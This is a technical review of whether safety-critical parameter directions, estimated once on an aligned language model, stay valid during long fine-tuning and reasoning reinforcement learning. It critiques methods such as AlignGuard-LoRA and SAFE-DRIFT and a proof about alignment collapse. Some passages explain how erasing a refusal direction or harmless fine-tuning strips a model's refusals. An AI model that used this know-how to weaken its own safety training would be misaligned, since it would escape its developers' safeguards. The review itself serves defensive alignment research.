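# Whether safety-critical parameter directions stay stable under long reasoning reinforcement learning

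## What is estimated on the aligned model, and what long training might change

Safety-critical directions are directions in a language model's weight space along which a small change strongly alters safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. In several methods for protecting safety training, a developer first estimates these directions on the aligned model, the checkpoint where safety training ends and further training starts. The developer then penalises or blocks movement along them during that further training.

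Developers typically make this estimate before the new training begins and don't update it afterwards, as Qi, Wang and colleagues note in *ASCENT* (2026). Peng, Zhang and colleagues, for example, compute a projection matrix once on the aligned model and pass every later weight update through it in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026). *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies guard models, which classify prompts as harmful or benign. It likewise takes a safety subspace from the starting model and holds it fixed throughout fine-tuning.

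Suppose a developer estimates the safety-critical directions on the aligned model, then trains it for 3,000 more steps on mathematics and programming problems. Every step changes the weights. The original estimate may still be close enough, or it may have become a stale estimate, one that fits the earlier checkpoint but not the current one. In that case, the developer is protecting the wrong directions and hindering learning somewhat. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing defences have this weakness because they address "only the initial snapshot of a fundamentally dynamic problem".

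### Directions in weights and directions in activations

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A typical model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model's layers compute from a particular prompt. A direction in weight space specifies how to change many weights together, such as raising one a little and lowering another by twice as much. A direction in activation space usually has only a few thousand coordinates and describes a pattern in the model's computation.

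The best-known activation direction is the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless prompts and helps cause refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) defined it as the difference between mean activations on the two kinds of prompt. Erasing it at every layer made chat models comply with harmful requests they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), however, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Steering along these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

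Each layer multiplies its incoming activations h by a weight matrix W. Peng and colleagues write the change in a layer's output, to first order, as W₀Δh + ΔWh₀, scaled by the slope of the layer's nonlinear function. Holding ΔW at zero removes only the second term, since changes in earlier layers can still alter h. If every weight in the network were frozen, the activations on a given prompt could not change either, but any method that permits learning must leave some weights free. The derivation also drops the product ΔWΔh, which is reasonable for small changes but harder to justify after thousands of training steps.

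### What the further training consists of

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate reference answers by raising the log-probability of each word in them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and an automatic check scores them, for instance by comparing a final number with the known result or by running a program against tests. In reasoning tasks, the answer usually follows a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that can run to thousands of words. Long reasoning RL is RLVR with such chains, continued for many hundreds or thousands of training steps.

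Most RLVR uses a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sampling 16 answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 point and wrong ones 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this comparison within the group replaces the value function that PPO, an older method, has to learn.

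Many recipes add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines the RLVR objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the model in training and a reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

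In the run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the penalty for drifting from the reference model had a coefficient β of 0.001. The engineers replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so the penalty never tied the model to a version more than 400 steps old. The penalty applied to answers to training questions in mathematics, coding and logic, so it did not directly constrain how the model replied to harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also started from a base model without safety training, so although the run is an example of a long training recipe, it cannot show how such a recipe affects alignment.

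SFT and RLVR may well disturb safety-critical directions differently. SFT trains the model on fixed text, which may be text it would rarely have written, while RLVR trains it on its own output, which changes as the model changes. A measurement of staleness under one method is therefore weak evidence about the other, and most available measurements come from SFT.

### The Fisher information matrix

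The usual instrument for finding sensitive weight directions is the Fisher information matrix. To compute it for safety, a developer takes a set of harmful prompts, lets the model write a response y to each prompt x, and computes the gradient g of the log-probability of that response. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which the log-probability changes as that weight moves. Multiplying g by its own transpose gives a square table, and averaging these tables over prompts and responses gives the matrix:

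F = E[ g gᵀ ],  with g = ∇ log p(y | x)

Its importance comes from what it predicts. For a small change in the weights, Δθ,

KL(old model ‖ new model) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The divergence is zero at the starting point and can never be negative, so it has no term proportional to Δθ alone and the approximation depends only on its curvature there. Martens (2014) shows in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that F is also the expected Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the log-probability loss, with the expectation taken over the model's own outputs. Springer and colleagues put the approximation's error on the order of the step length cubed. To relate the formula to safety, they assume that the aligned model already produces exactly the ideal distribution of answers, in which case any loss of safety equals the KL divergence on the safety prompts. They call this assumption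 idealised. In practice, the divergence also counts harmless changes, such as a refusal becoming shorter or more polite.

A model with 7 billion weights has a Fisher matrix with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, so every practical method keeps only part of it. One option is to keep the diagonal, which holds one number per weight, called the weight's Fisher importance. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) describes this number as a measure of how much the output would change if that weight moved slightly. Protection methods use it to set how strongly they hold the weight in place. Another option is to approximate the leading eigenvectors, the directions in which the matrix is largest. Following Springer and colleagues, we define the safety subspace as the span of the few leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix on safety prompts.

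The diagonal of F and its eigenvectors can give very different summaries. In a hypothetical model with two weights, where F has 1 in both diagonal entries and 0.9 in both off-diagonal entries, the weights look equally important from the diagonal alone. The eigenvectors show that the curvature is 1.9 for raising both weights by the same amount, but 0.1 for raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. A step of the same length therefore causes 19 times as much divergence in the first direction as in the second.

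Researchers also use "safety direction" for other objects. Qi and colleagues use it for the main components of the gradient of a safety score. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the change in a model's weights over a round of safety training. Neither is an eigenvector of F, and a result about one of the three may not hold for the others.

### True and empirical Fisher

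The definition of F requires responses generated by the model. Many implementations instead use fixed target answers from a dataset, which gives what is called the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that this name is misleading because the targets are not sampled from the model's distribution. The empirical Fisher is therefore not an estimate of the true Fisher and need not capture curvature at all. The two become similar when the model's distribution is close to the one that produced the targets, but Kunstner and colleagues think the necessary conditions are unlikely to hold in practice.

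For example, in a model with one weight that sets the probability p of refusing through the standard logistic function, the true Fisher is p(1 − p). With refusal as the fixed target, the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)².

| Probability of refusing | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher, refusal as target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

As refusal falls from 0.50 to 0.10, the true Fisher shrinks while the empirical Fisher more than triples. The empirical Fisher can therefore rise because the model has stopped refusing, even if curvature has not increased. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes its safety Fisher this way, with refusals as targets, so the same caution applies to its curvature figures.

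How much the choice matters for protection is less clear. Van de Ven compared versions on small image classifiers that learned one task after another. On the harder benchmark, average accuracy was 84.9% with the exact diagonal, 83.3% with the empirical one and 69.5% with no protection, so using a Fisher penalty mattered far more than the choice between these two versions. On the easier benchmark, the best accuracies hardly differed, but a common shortcut that squares the summed gradient of a whole batch needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible for a language model, so sampling from the model is the nearest practical equivalent of the exact calculation.

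Whichever version of the matrix a developer picks, it describes one set of prompts and one set of weights. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes the dependence on weights in its bound on divergence from the pretrained starting point. The bound sums the movement at each training step, weighted by the Fisher matrix computed at that step's weights, then multiplies the sum by a correction factor for the mismatch with the starting matrix. The factor is 1 if curvature along the updates has not changed. The bound also grows with the number of steps, so it is a loose guarantee for a run of thousands of steps.

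### Four ways for an estimate to stay valid

"The directions are stable" can mean at least four things, and experiments that seem to conflict have often tested different ones.

The rotation test measures whether the direction still points the same way. Researchers compare single directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They compare subspaces by principal angles, which are all zero if there is no rotation. Qi and colleagues re-estimated their safety directions during SFT and found an average similarity above 0.8 after 16 steps in all 16 combinations of model and task, with a gradual decline as training went on. For two single directions, 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, which is still a close match in a space with so many dimensions. Their score also weights each component by its strength, so it can fall without any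 rotation. The result covers only tens of steps of SFT, and extending it to 3,000 steps of RL would be guesswork.

The curvature test checks whether the sensitivities, or the ranking of weights by importance, have stayed the same. In the two-weight example, changing the 0.9 entries to −0.9 leaves both Fisher importances at 1 but turns the leading eigenvector through 90 degrees, so a developer who tracked only the diagonal would miss the change. If every entry of F instead grows tenfold, no direction rotates, but the same step does ten times the damage and the old penalty is too weak. Guo and colleagues found a related split in real models, where a little harmless SFT sharply raised their measure of safety curvature in the last layers while a refusal signal remained readable inside the model.

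A direction can also keep its orientation but have less effect on behaviour. The causal test is therefore to erase the direction, add it, or move the weights along it, and measure whether refusal changes. In released checkpoints of OLMo, an open family of language models, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that refusal directions were nearly the same from SFT onwards, although erasing them removed much less refusal at the SFT checkpoint than at later ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) gives one reason to measure orientation and effect on behaviour separately. After fine-tuning, harmful prompts may activate a direction less strongly or cluster differently within the same subspace, and a principal angle between subspaces does not detect either change.

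The protection test asks whether holding the model back along the old directions keeps it safe, which is what the developer ultimately wants to know. Passing the other three tests does not settle this. Wang and colleagues followed the model Qwen3-8B through SFT on harmless instructions. Movement along their safety direction stayed near zero, while the model's safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. The weights drifted instead along directions obtained by training on harmful data, so blocking movement along the safety direction would have prevented almost none of this drift. The safety direction had nonetheless passed a causal test at the outset, because steering the starting model's weights along it raised safety.

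*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites earlier evidence that freezing the neurons identified as safety-critical does not generally stop later fine-tuning attacks. In a stress test, *Safety Anchor* (2026) found that activations stayed at a nearly constant distance from those of the aligned model between steps 120 and 480, while the harmfulness score rose from 12 to 59. The test measured total distance rather than movement along any particular direction, but it shows that a steady distance from the aligned model does not guarantee that a model remains safe.

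A model can also pass the protection test for reasons unrelated to the protection. Training on mathematics may never push the model towards complying with harmful requests, in which case it would stay safe however far the protected directions had turned. Cho and colleagues report RLVR models that kept their safety behaviour without any such protection. A safe model at the end of a protected run is therefore evidence for the method only if an unprotected run with the same data and number of steps ends up less safe.

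## Protection with a Fisher matrix computed once: AlignGuard-LoRA

Penalties based on a fixed Fisher matrix come from research on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC penalizes changes to each weight, with larger penalties for weights that matter more to the old task. AlignGuard-LoRA, from August 2025, applies the idea to language models, where the old skill is refusing harmful requests.

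### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Suppose a network has learned task A from data D_A and now trains on task B with separate data D_B. Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on the weights θ. All the information from task A is therefore in the middle term, which is intractable for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which replaces this term with a parabola around the old weights θ*:

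log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant − gᵀ(θ − θ*) − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

Here g and H are the first and second derivatives of the old loss at θ*. If θ* is a minimum of that loss, g is zero and the linear term disappears. Replacing H with the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which approximates the curvature near a minimum, gives the loss that EWC minimises:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher importance of weight i, and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one.

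The derivation assumes that the old weights are at a minimum of the loss and that the curvature stays constant as training moves the weights away from it. The first assumption is doubtful for an aligned model, since developers stop safety training when the model behaves well enough, whether or not the gradient has reached zero. Developers can avoid this assumption by preserving the model's output distribution instead of a loss, because the KL divergence from the aligned model is by definition lowest at the aligned weights. They would still have to assume constant curvature, which becomes harder to defend the further the weights move.

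EWC worked well on small classifiers. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and the networks learned the new tasks without losing the old ones. Penalizing changes to all weights equally left the networks too little freedom to learn. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, likewise found much less forgetting than in unprotected training, with slightly less efficient learning of new tasks.

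Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested EWC with reinforcement learning, on sets of ten Atari games. Agents without EWC never reached a total score of 1, where 10 means at least human level on every game. Agents with EWC learned several games, though they did not match ten separately trained networks. This is encouraging for RL, but the agents computed a Fisher matrix at every switch between games rather than relying on a single early estimate, and EWC protected a game only after 20 million frames of play.

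To test the quality of the Fisher estimate itself, Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained an agent on one game and then added noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher importance did less damage than uniform noise, so the importances were informative. But noise restricted to directions that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher matrix, did just as much damage as the noise on low-importance weights. The agent had not trained on anything else in between, so a Fisher estimate can underestimate the importance of some directions even before further training makes it outdated.

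### The penalty with three weights

A toy model has three weights, each equal to the log-odds of refusing one kind of harmful request. The aligned model refuses these requests with probability 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50. The Fisher importance of each weight is p(1 − p), as in the logistic example above, and λ is 1. If further training pushes every weight downwards with a constant force of 0.04, each weight stops where the penalty pulls it back with equal force, after moving by 0.04 divided by its importance.

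| Weight | Refusal before | Frozen importance | Movement | Penalty | Actual KL divergence | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | −4.04 | 0.081 | 0.403 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.09 | −0.44 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.16 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.46 |

The total penalty is 0.093, while the actual divergence is 0.417, about 4.5 times as large. Nearly all of the error comes from the first weight. Its frozen importance is tiny because a small change in log-odds hardly affects a refusal that is almost certain. The penalty therefore lets this weight move furthest, and refusal falls from 99% to 64%. At its new position, the weight has an importance of 0.23, 23 times the frozen value. A penalty of the same strength on the exact KL divergence would have kept refusal at 95%.

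If the push is one tenth as strong, the first weight moves by only 0.4, and the penalty understates its divergence by about 13%. A frozen matrix that is adequate for a short run can therefore be badly wrong for a long one. Real weights affect many kinds of prompt, and their importance can fall as well as rise. When it falls, the old penalty is stricter than necessary.

### How AlignGuard-LoRA builds its penalty

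Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns an update AB, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 update has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of about 16.8 million. Standard LoRA's loss has no term that discourages updates from damaging the model's refusal of harmful requests. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) introduces AlignGuard-LoRA, which adds such terms.

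The method starts by estimating an empirical Fisher matrix for each layer from the gradients on a batch of typically 256 examples. It then finds the matrix's eigenvectors and keeps the leading ones, enough to cover a chosen share of the total curvature, by default 80%. If U holds these eigenvectors as columns, P_A = UUᵀ is the projection onto the directions they span. The update then splits into two parts:

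ΔW_A = P_A(AB),  ΔW_T = (I − P_A)(AB)

Das and colleagues call the first part alignment-critical and the second task-specific. The training loss becomes

L_task + λ_A ‖F^½ ΔW_A‖² + λ_T ‖H^½ ΔW_T‖² + collision penalties

The second term is based on EWC's quadratic penalty. In the paper's example, it penalises movement along a direction with Fisher value 9 nine times as heavily as the same movement along one with value 1. The third term stabilises task learning, and its H is a separate weighting matrix, not the second derivatives from the EWC derivation. The collision penalties are meant to keep the two parts of the update from interfering. One penalises large entries in the same positions of both matrices, and the other penalises the squared cosine between them.

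The cosine penalty should do nothing, because a projection and its complement always produce orthogonal matrices, as the paper's appendix acknowledges, and the cosine is therefore zero throughout training. But Das and colleagues report that drift rises by 11.4% without the penalty. They also report that the leading angle between the two parts grows from about 35 degrees to more than 70, although the columns of the two matrices should be at 90 degrees from the start. Given these results, the code may well differ from the equations.

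The paper is also unclear about what the protected directions represent. It computes the Fisher matrix from the loss on the new task in one passage, but from "alignment-sensitive tokens" in an appendix. If the task loss is used, the leading eigenvectors are the directions to which the new task is most sensitive, and penalising changes along them could obstruct learning without protecting safety. The paper's quadratic approximation also requires the gradient of the loss to be near zero at the aligned weights, which cannot be true of a task the model still has to learn.

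To check that the directions matter for safety, Das and colleagues moved the starting model's weights along individual eigenvectors and found that refusal dropped more along those with larger eigenvalues. This is a causal test of the kind described earlier, but only at the starting weights. Also, a large step in any sensitive direction might damage refusal along with everything else.

The paper also contradicts itself on whether the estimate is fixed. Its FAQ describes computing the Fisher matrix "once at the beginning of fine-tuning" and suggests reusing the result across tasks, but its implementation notes describe recomputing P_A every 1,000 steps, which would refresh the estimate several times in each run. Das and colleagues do not compare the two versions, so their results cannot show whether a single estimate would have been enough.

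### Results and ablations

Das and colleagues fine-tuned a model they describe as LLaMA 3 (7B) for 5,000 to 8,000 steps, with 64 sequences per batch and rank-8 LoRA updates. They used supervised training on tasks such as summarisation, question answering and dialogue, with no reinforcement learning. They mention reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mainly as a way to instil safe behaviour before their method protects it.

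These runs have a number of steps comparable to long reasoning RL, but they used fixed training text and limited each weight matrix to a low-rank update. The penalties also strengthen at first and then decay over 80% of training, so protection is weakest late in the run, when the fixed Fisher estimate has had the most time to become outdated.

Das and colleagues built DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts, to measure drift. GPT-4 classified the responses as refusal, compliance or hedging, and people checked a sample of 1,000. The drift score is the absolute change in refusal on unsafe prompts plus half the absolute change in toxicity. A model that becomes more cautious therefore also counts as having drifted.

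After fine-tuning on summarisation, refusal of unsafe prompts fell from 91.3% to 71.4% with standard LoRA but was 92.3% with AlignGuard-LoRA. AlignGuard-LoRA's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, was less than 0.4 points below that of standard LoRA. If the refusal figures are right, the method protected refusal almost completely with little loss of task performance. The paper describes the same result as a 50% reduction in drift, but going from a 19.9-point change to a 1-point change is a reduction of about 95%. Toxicity may account for the difference, but the paper does not give the calculation.

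The ablations, in which Das and colleagues removed one component at a time, are the most direct evidence on the Fisher penalty:

| Component removed | Reported rise in drift |
|---|---|
| Split into two parts | 22% |
| Fisher penalty | 17% (17.2% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Both collision penalties | 14.8% |
| Cosine penalty alone | 11.4% |

AlignGuard-LoRA does not specify whether these increases are relative or in percentage points. With the full method, refusal in the summarisation test changed by 1 point, so a relative rise of 17% would be less than a fifth of a point, while a rise of 17 points would be most of the damage that standard LoRA did. Another passage gives a range of 8–15% for removing individual components, which excludes the 17% figure.

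Even on the more favourable reading, the ablation shows only that the penalty helps. Das and colleagues do not report a run with an equally strong penalty on randomly chosen directions, so the benefit could come from restraining the update in general. If it does, stale directions would hardly affect the method.

The leading eigenvectors in the paper were similar when computed from two separate batches of data, with an average cosine similarity above 0.95 in layers 10 to 28 and about 0.87 in early layers. This is good evidence that a modest batch is enough to estimate them. But both batches went through the same weights, so the result doesn't show whether the eigenvectors rotate during training. Das and colleagues suggest comparing eigenvectors before and after fine-tuning to study safety failures, but they report no such comparison.

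The AlignGuard-LoRA paper comes closest to testing the effect of training length in its analysis of forgetting on 12 kinds of text, with up to 100 million training tokens. It fits a power law to the rise in loss on general pretraining text. For scientific papers, the exponent was 0.30 with standard LoRA and 0.28 with AlignGuard-LoRA, so doubling the data increased the main forgetting term by 23% and 21% respectively. This loss measures general language ability, so refusal could have followed a different curve.

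### SAFE-DRIFT: a drift budget for choosing data

A fixed Fisher matrix can also guide a developer before training begins. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, use one to choose training examples that improve a target skill without changing other behaviour too much. They estimate the true Fisher matrix F at the starting weights. They then look for the small update Δθ that most improves the target skill, subject to two limits:

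½ Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ρ  and  ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

The first limit caps drift and the second caps the length of the update. When both limits constrain the solution, the best update is proportional to −(F + αI)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the target loss and α is chosen to meet the drift limit. This update moves less in directions where F is large. The algorithm selects the examples whose combined gradient step comes closest to that update, and the developer fine-tunes on them in a single pass, with no penalty during training.

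Jung and colleagues prove that the actual KL divergence is at most ρ + Mε³/6, where ρ is the KL budget, ε is the maximum length of the update, and M bounds the third derivatives near the starting weights. They then show that the probability of any set of undesirable outputs can rise by at most the square root of half that bound. If the cubic term is ignored, a budget of 0.00001 limits the increase to about 0.2 percentage points, while a budget of 1 allows 71 points and guarantees very little. Their experiments used both budgets. The cubic term also grows a thousandfold when the maximum update length increases tenfold.

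The method reduced drift in practice. When a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was fine-tuned on medical questions, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell by 0.038, compared with 0.062 to 0.083 for four other ways of selecting data. Medical accuracy also improved less, by 1.5 points compared with 2.1 to 3.9. Jung and colleagues tried to preserve behaviours including truthfulness, social bias, mathematics and general knowledge. They did not test refusal of harmful requests, so the results are only indirectly relevant to safety training.

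Unlike Das and colleagues, they checked the frozen matrix's predictions against measurements taken after training. Across a range of budgets, the rank correlation between predicted drift and measured KL divergence was 0.967 in the medical setting and 0.670 in an emotional-support setting. The matrix was therefore useful for ranking training sets by how much drift they would cause. But a rank correlation can be high even if every prediction is several times too small, and a developer who relies on a numerical budget also needs the predicted amount of drift to be accurate.

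All these tests used supervised fine-tuning. Jung and colleagues warn that their local approximation might fail under reinforcement learning, where updates can grow large as the model moves away from its starting point. They have not tested this, but the concern follows from their error bound.

### What stays frozen, and how to check it

The table covers the version of AlignGuard-LoRA that estimates the Fisher matrix once. EWC also freezes the first two quantities while the model learns a new task.

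| Frozen quantity | Method | What to compute at the current weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Both | KL divergence from the aligned model on safety prompts, to compare with ½ΔθᵀFΔθ |
| Fisher matrix | Both | A new matrix on the same prompts, with newly sampled responses if it is a true Fisher |
| Leading eigenvectors, and so P_A | Both (P_A only in AlignGuard-LoRA) | Principal angles between the old and new eigenvectors |
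| Number of protected directions | AlignGuard-LoRA | Share of the new matrix's total curvature that lies in the old directions |
| Link between those directions and refusal | AlignGuard-LoRA | Change in refusal after a small step along each old direction |
| Target and candidate gradients, α and the chosen examples | SAFE-DRIFT | New gradients, and the examples they would select |

The KL comparison takes the least compute of the checks, because it needs only the two models' output probabilities. A matrix that keeps only its leading eigenvectors misses some divergence from the beginning, so a developer should look for a gap between the measured KL and the quadratic estimate that widens during training. A widening gap shows that the estimate is failing, but the developer needs to compute a new Fisher matrix to find out whether the directions have rotated or the curvature has grown.

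Das and colleagues report that a Fisher estimate takes under two minutes for a 7-billion-weight model with 24 LoRA layers. At that speed, checking every 500 steps would add about half an hour to an 8,000-step run. A true Fisher would take longer for a reasoning model, because each check would need newly sampled chains of thought.

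## A proof about fixed safety subspaces: "The Geometry of Alignment Collapse"

Developers would need such checks most if a frozen estimate of the safety subspace were bound to fail. In February 2026, Springer and colleagues set out to prove a similar claim, that fine-tuning can curve into the safety subspace even when it starts at right angles to it. Their proof covers a narrower case than their conclusions about existing defences, and the difference matters for any method that projects every update.

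Springer and colleagues dispute the view that harmless fine-tuning hardly touches the safety subspace. That would be true if fine-tuning moved the weights at random, because a random direction in a space of n dimensions has on average only d/n of its squared length inside a given d-dimensional subspace. For 100 protected directions in a model with 1.7 billion weights, that is about 6 parts in 100 million. They object that updates follow the structure of the task, and that the Fisher matrix changes as the weights move. They also cite earlier experiments in which fewer than 100 training steps on ordinary instruction data sharply weakened refusal.

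### The Alignment Instability Condition

Let F be the Fisher matrix on safety prompts at the aligned weights θ*, and P the projection onto its d leading eigenvectors. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at θ*, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the d-th eigenvalue of F is at least λ, and all the smaller ones together add up to at most ε.
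- Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so the first step of training hardly enters the safety subspace.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ. The vector Hg describes how the gradient turns as training proceeds, and some of that turn has to point into the safety subspace.

The new idea is curvature coupling. Training on mathematics might first improve the model along directions that don't affect refusal. As the parameters change, so does the direction of steepest improvement, and it may then include a component that affects refusal, which plain gradient descent does nothing to avoid.

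The coupling depends on both the new task and the aligned model, so the same model could meet the condition for one training set and not for another. Springer and colleagues prove the loss of alignment only for cases that meet the condition, although they call the loss inevitable. They did not measure γ in any model because they thought the second derivatives would take too much computation. Computing the full matrix H is infeasible, but the condition requires only the product Hg, which a developer can approximate from the difference between two gradients taken at nearby points.

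### From a bent path to fourth-power damage

The proof replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, an idealised version with infinitely small steps. Time t then corresponds roughly to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For short times, the weights follow

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) H g + O(t³)

The first term is almost orthogonal to the safety subspace, so the movement into it comes mainly from the second. Weighted by sensitivity, this movement satisfies

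‖F^½ P (θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ (γ/2) t² − √λ₁ ε t − O(t³)

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F. If λ₁ is 100, ε is 0.01 and γ is 2, the quadratic term overtakes the linear one at t = 0.1.

The damage is about half the square of this movement, because the KL divergence is quadratic in the weights. The movement grows as t², so the damage grows as (γ²/8)t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the movement by 4 and the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues suggest that this growth explains why some models seem safe for a number of steps and then fail abruptly.

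A model with two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism. Suppose x adds directly to the log-odds of refusing, y has no effect on refusal, and the new task's loss is −y − 2xy. Both weights start at zero, where the gradient is entirely along y. As y grows, training starts to increase x too, and after a short training time t, y ≈ t and x ≈ t². If p is the initial probability of refusal, the damage is about ½p(1 − p)t⁴, as the fourth-power law predicts. Refusal becomes more likely in this example, but the change still counts as damage because damage in this law means any divergence from the aligned model.

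However, the general proof has a gap where it combines drift with damage. The quadratic estimate of damage has an error of up to a constant times the cube of the distance moved. That distance grows in proportion to t, so the error can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The lower bound can therefore fall below zero at the short times for which the expansion of the path is valid. It is still plausible that damage grows as t⁴ at first when the initial direction has no first-order effect on any response, but the size of that damage depends on how the Fisher matrix changes along the path as well as on γ.

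### How far the subspace can rotate

Springer and colleagues deal with a changing Fisher matrix in an appendix. They assume that it is Lipschitz near the aligned weights, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖F(θ) − F(θ*)‖ ≤ L ‖θ − θ*‖

They also define the eigenvalue gap Λ = λ_d − λ_{d+1}, the difference between the smallest eigenvalue inside the safety subspace and the largest one outside it. A theorem by Davis and Kahan from 1970 then limits the rotation:

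‖P(θ) − P(θ*)‖ ≤ 2L ‖θ − θ*‖ / Λ

The left-hand side is the sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new subspaces. With a gap of 100, a change of 25 in the Fisher matrix allows a rotation of at most 30 degrees. At a change of 50, the bound allows 90 degrees and no longer rules out any rotation. The actual rotation may be much smaller than the bound allows. Springer and colleagues do not estimate L, so a developer cannot use the bound to calculate after how many training steps to stop trusting the old directions.

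Low-rank sensitivity guarantees a gap of at least λ − ε. A developer who keeps enough eigenvectors to cover 80% of the curvature, as in AlignGuard-LoRA, has no such guarantee. If the last direction kept and the first one dropped have nearly equal eigenvalues, a tiny change in the matrix can swap them. The swap would produce a large principal angle but matter little, because the two directions were about equally sensitive.

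Rotation is more serious when a sensitive direction turns towards one along which training moves the weights. Suppose the sensitive direction has curvature 100, all others have none, and training moves the weights by 0.3 at right angles to the protected direction. If the sensitive direction has turned from the protected direction towards this movement by an angle φ, the KL divergence is ½ × 100 × (0.3 sin φ)² nats, using natural logarithms.

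| Rotation towards the movement | Cost if it is complete before the move | Cost if it builds up steadily during the move |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 nats | 0 nats |
| 10° | 0.14 nats | 0.03 nats |
| 30° | 1.13 nats | 0.38 nats |

At 1.13 nats, the new model gives the aligned model's own responses about a third of their former probability, on geometric average. The last column assumes that the tilt grows in proportion to the distance moved, which is more realistic for a single run. The table is a worst case in one respect, because a direction in a space with billions of dimensions can turn by 30 degrees without turning towards the update at all.

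### Projecting every step

The theorem describes training that starts orthogonal to the safety subspace and is unconstrained after that. Some defences instead remove the protected component from every update. If every update is projected with the same I − P, the total movement has no component in the original subspace, however many steps are taken. The projected path may still bend, but never into that subspace, so the coupling term is zero and the Alignment Instability Condition does not hold.

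Springer and colleagues nonetheless conclude that projections fail unless developers keep updating them, because coupling bends the path back into sensitive regions. But coupling cannot do this if the developer projects the path at every step. Any harm must then come from rotation, higher-order terms or the small curvature outside the protected subspace. That curvature could matter in a long training run. Even if it is only 0.1, a movement of length 5 causes 1.25 nats of harm.

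The developer also has to project the finished update, not just the gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can reintroduce a component that the projection removed.

Peng and colleagues project each weight update using a matrix computed from activations instead of the Fisher matrix. The projection confines updates to input directions that harmful prompts barely use, which are the matrix's eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a small threshold. If those eigenvalues were exactly zero and a layer's inputs stayed the same, its outputs on the sampled prompts could not change, however far the weights moved. This protection doesn't rely on a quadratic approximation. It can weaken if earlier layers change the inputs, if small output changes accumulate, or if new harmful prompts use directions that the sample missed.

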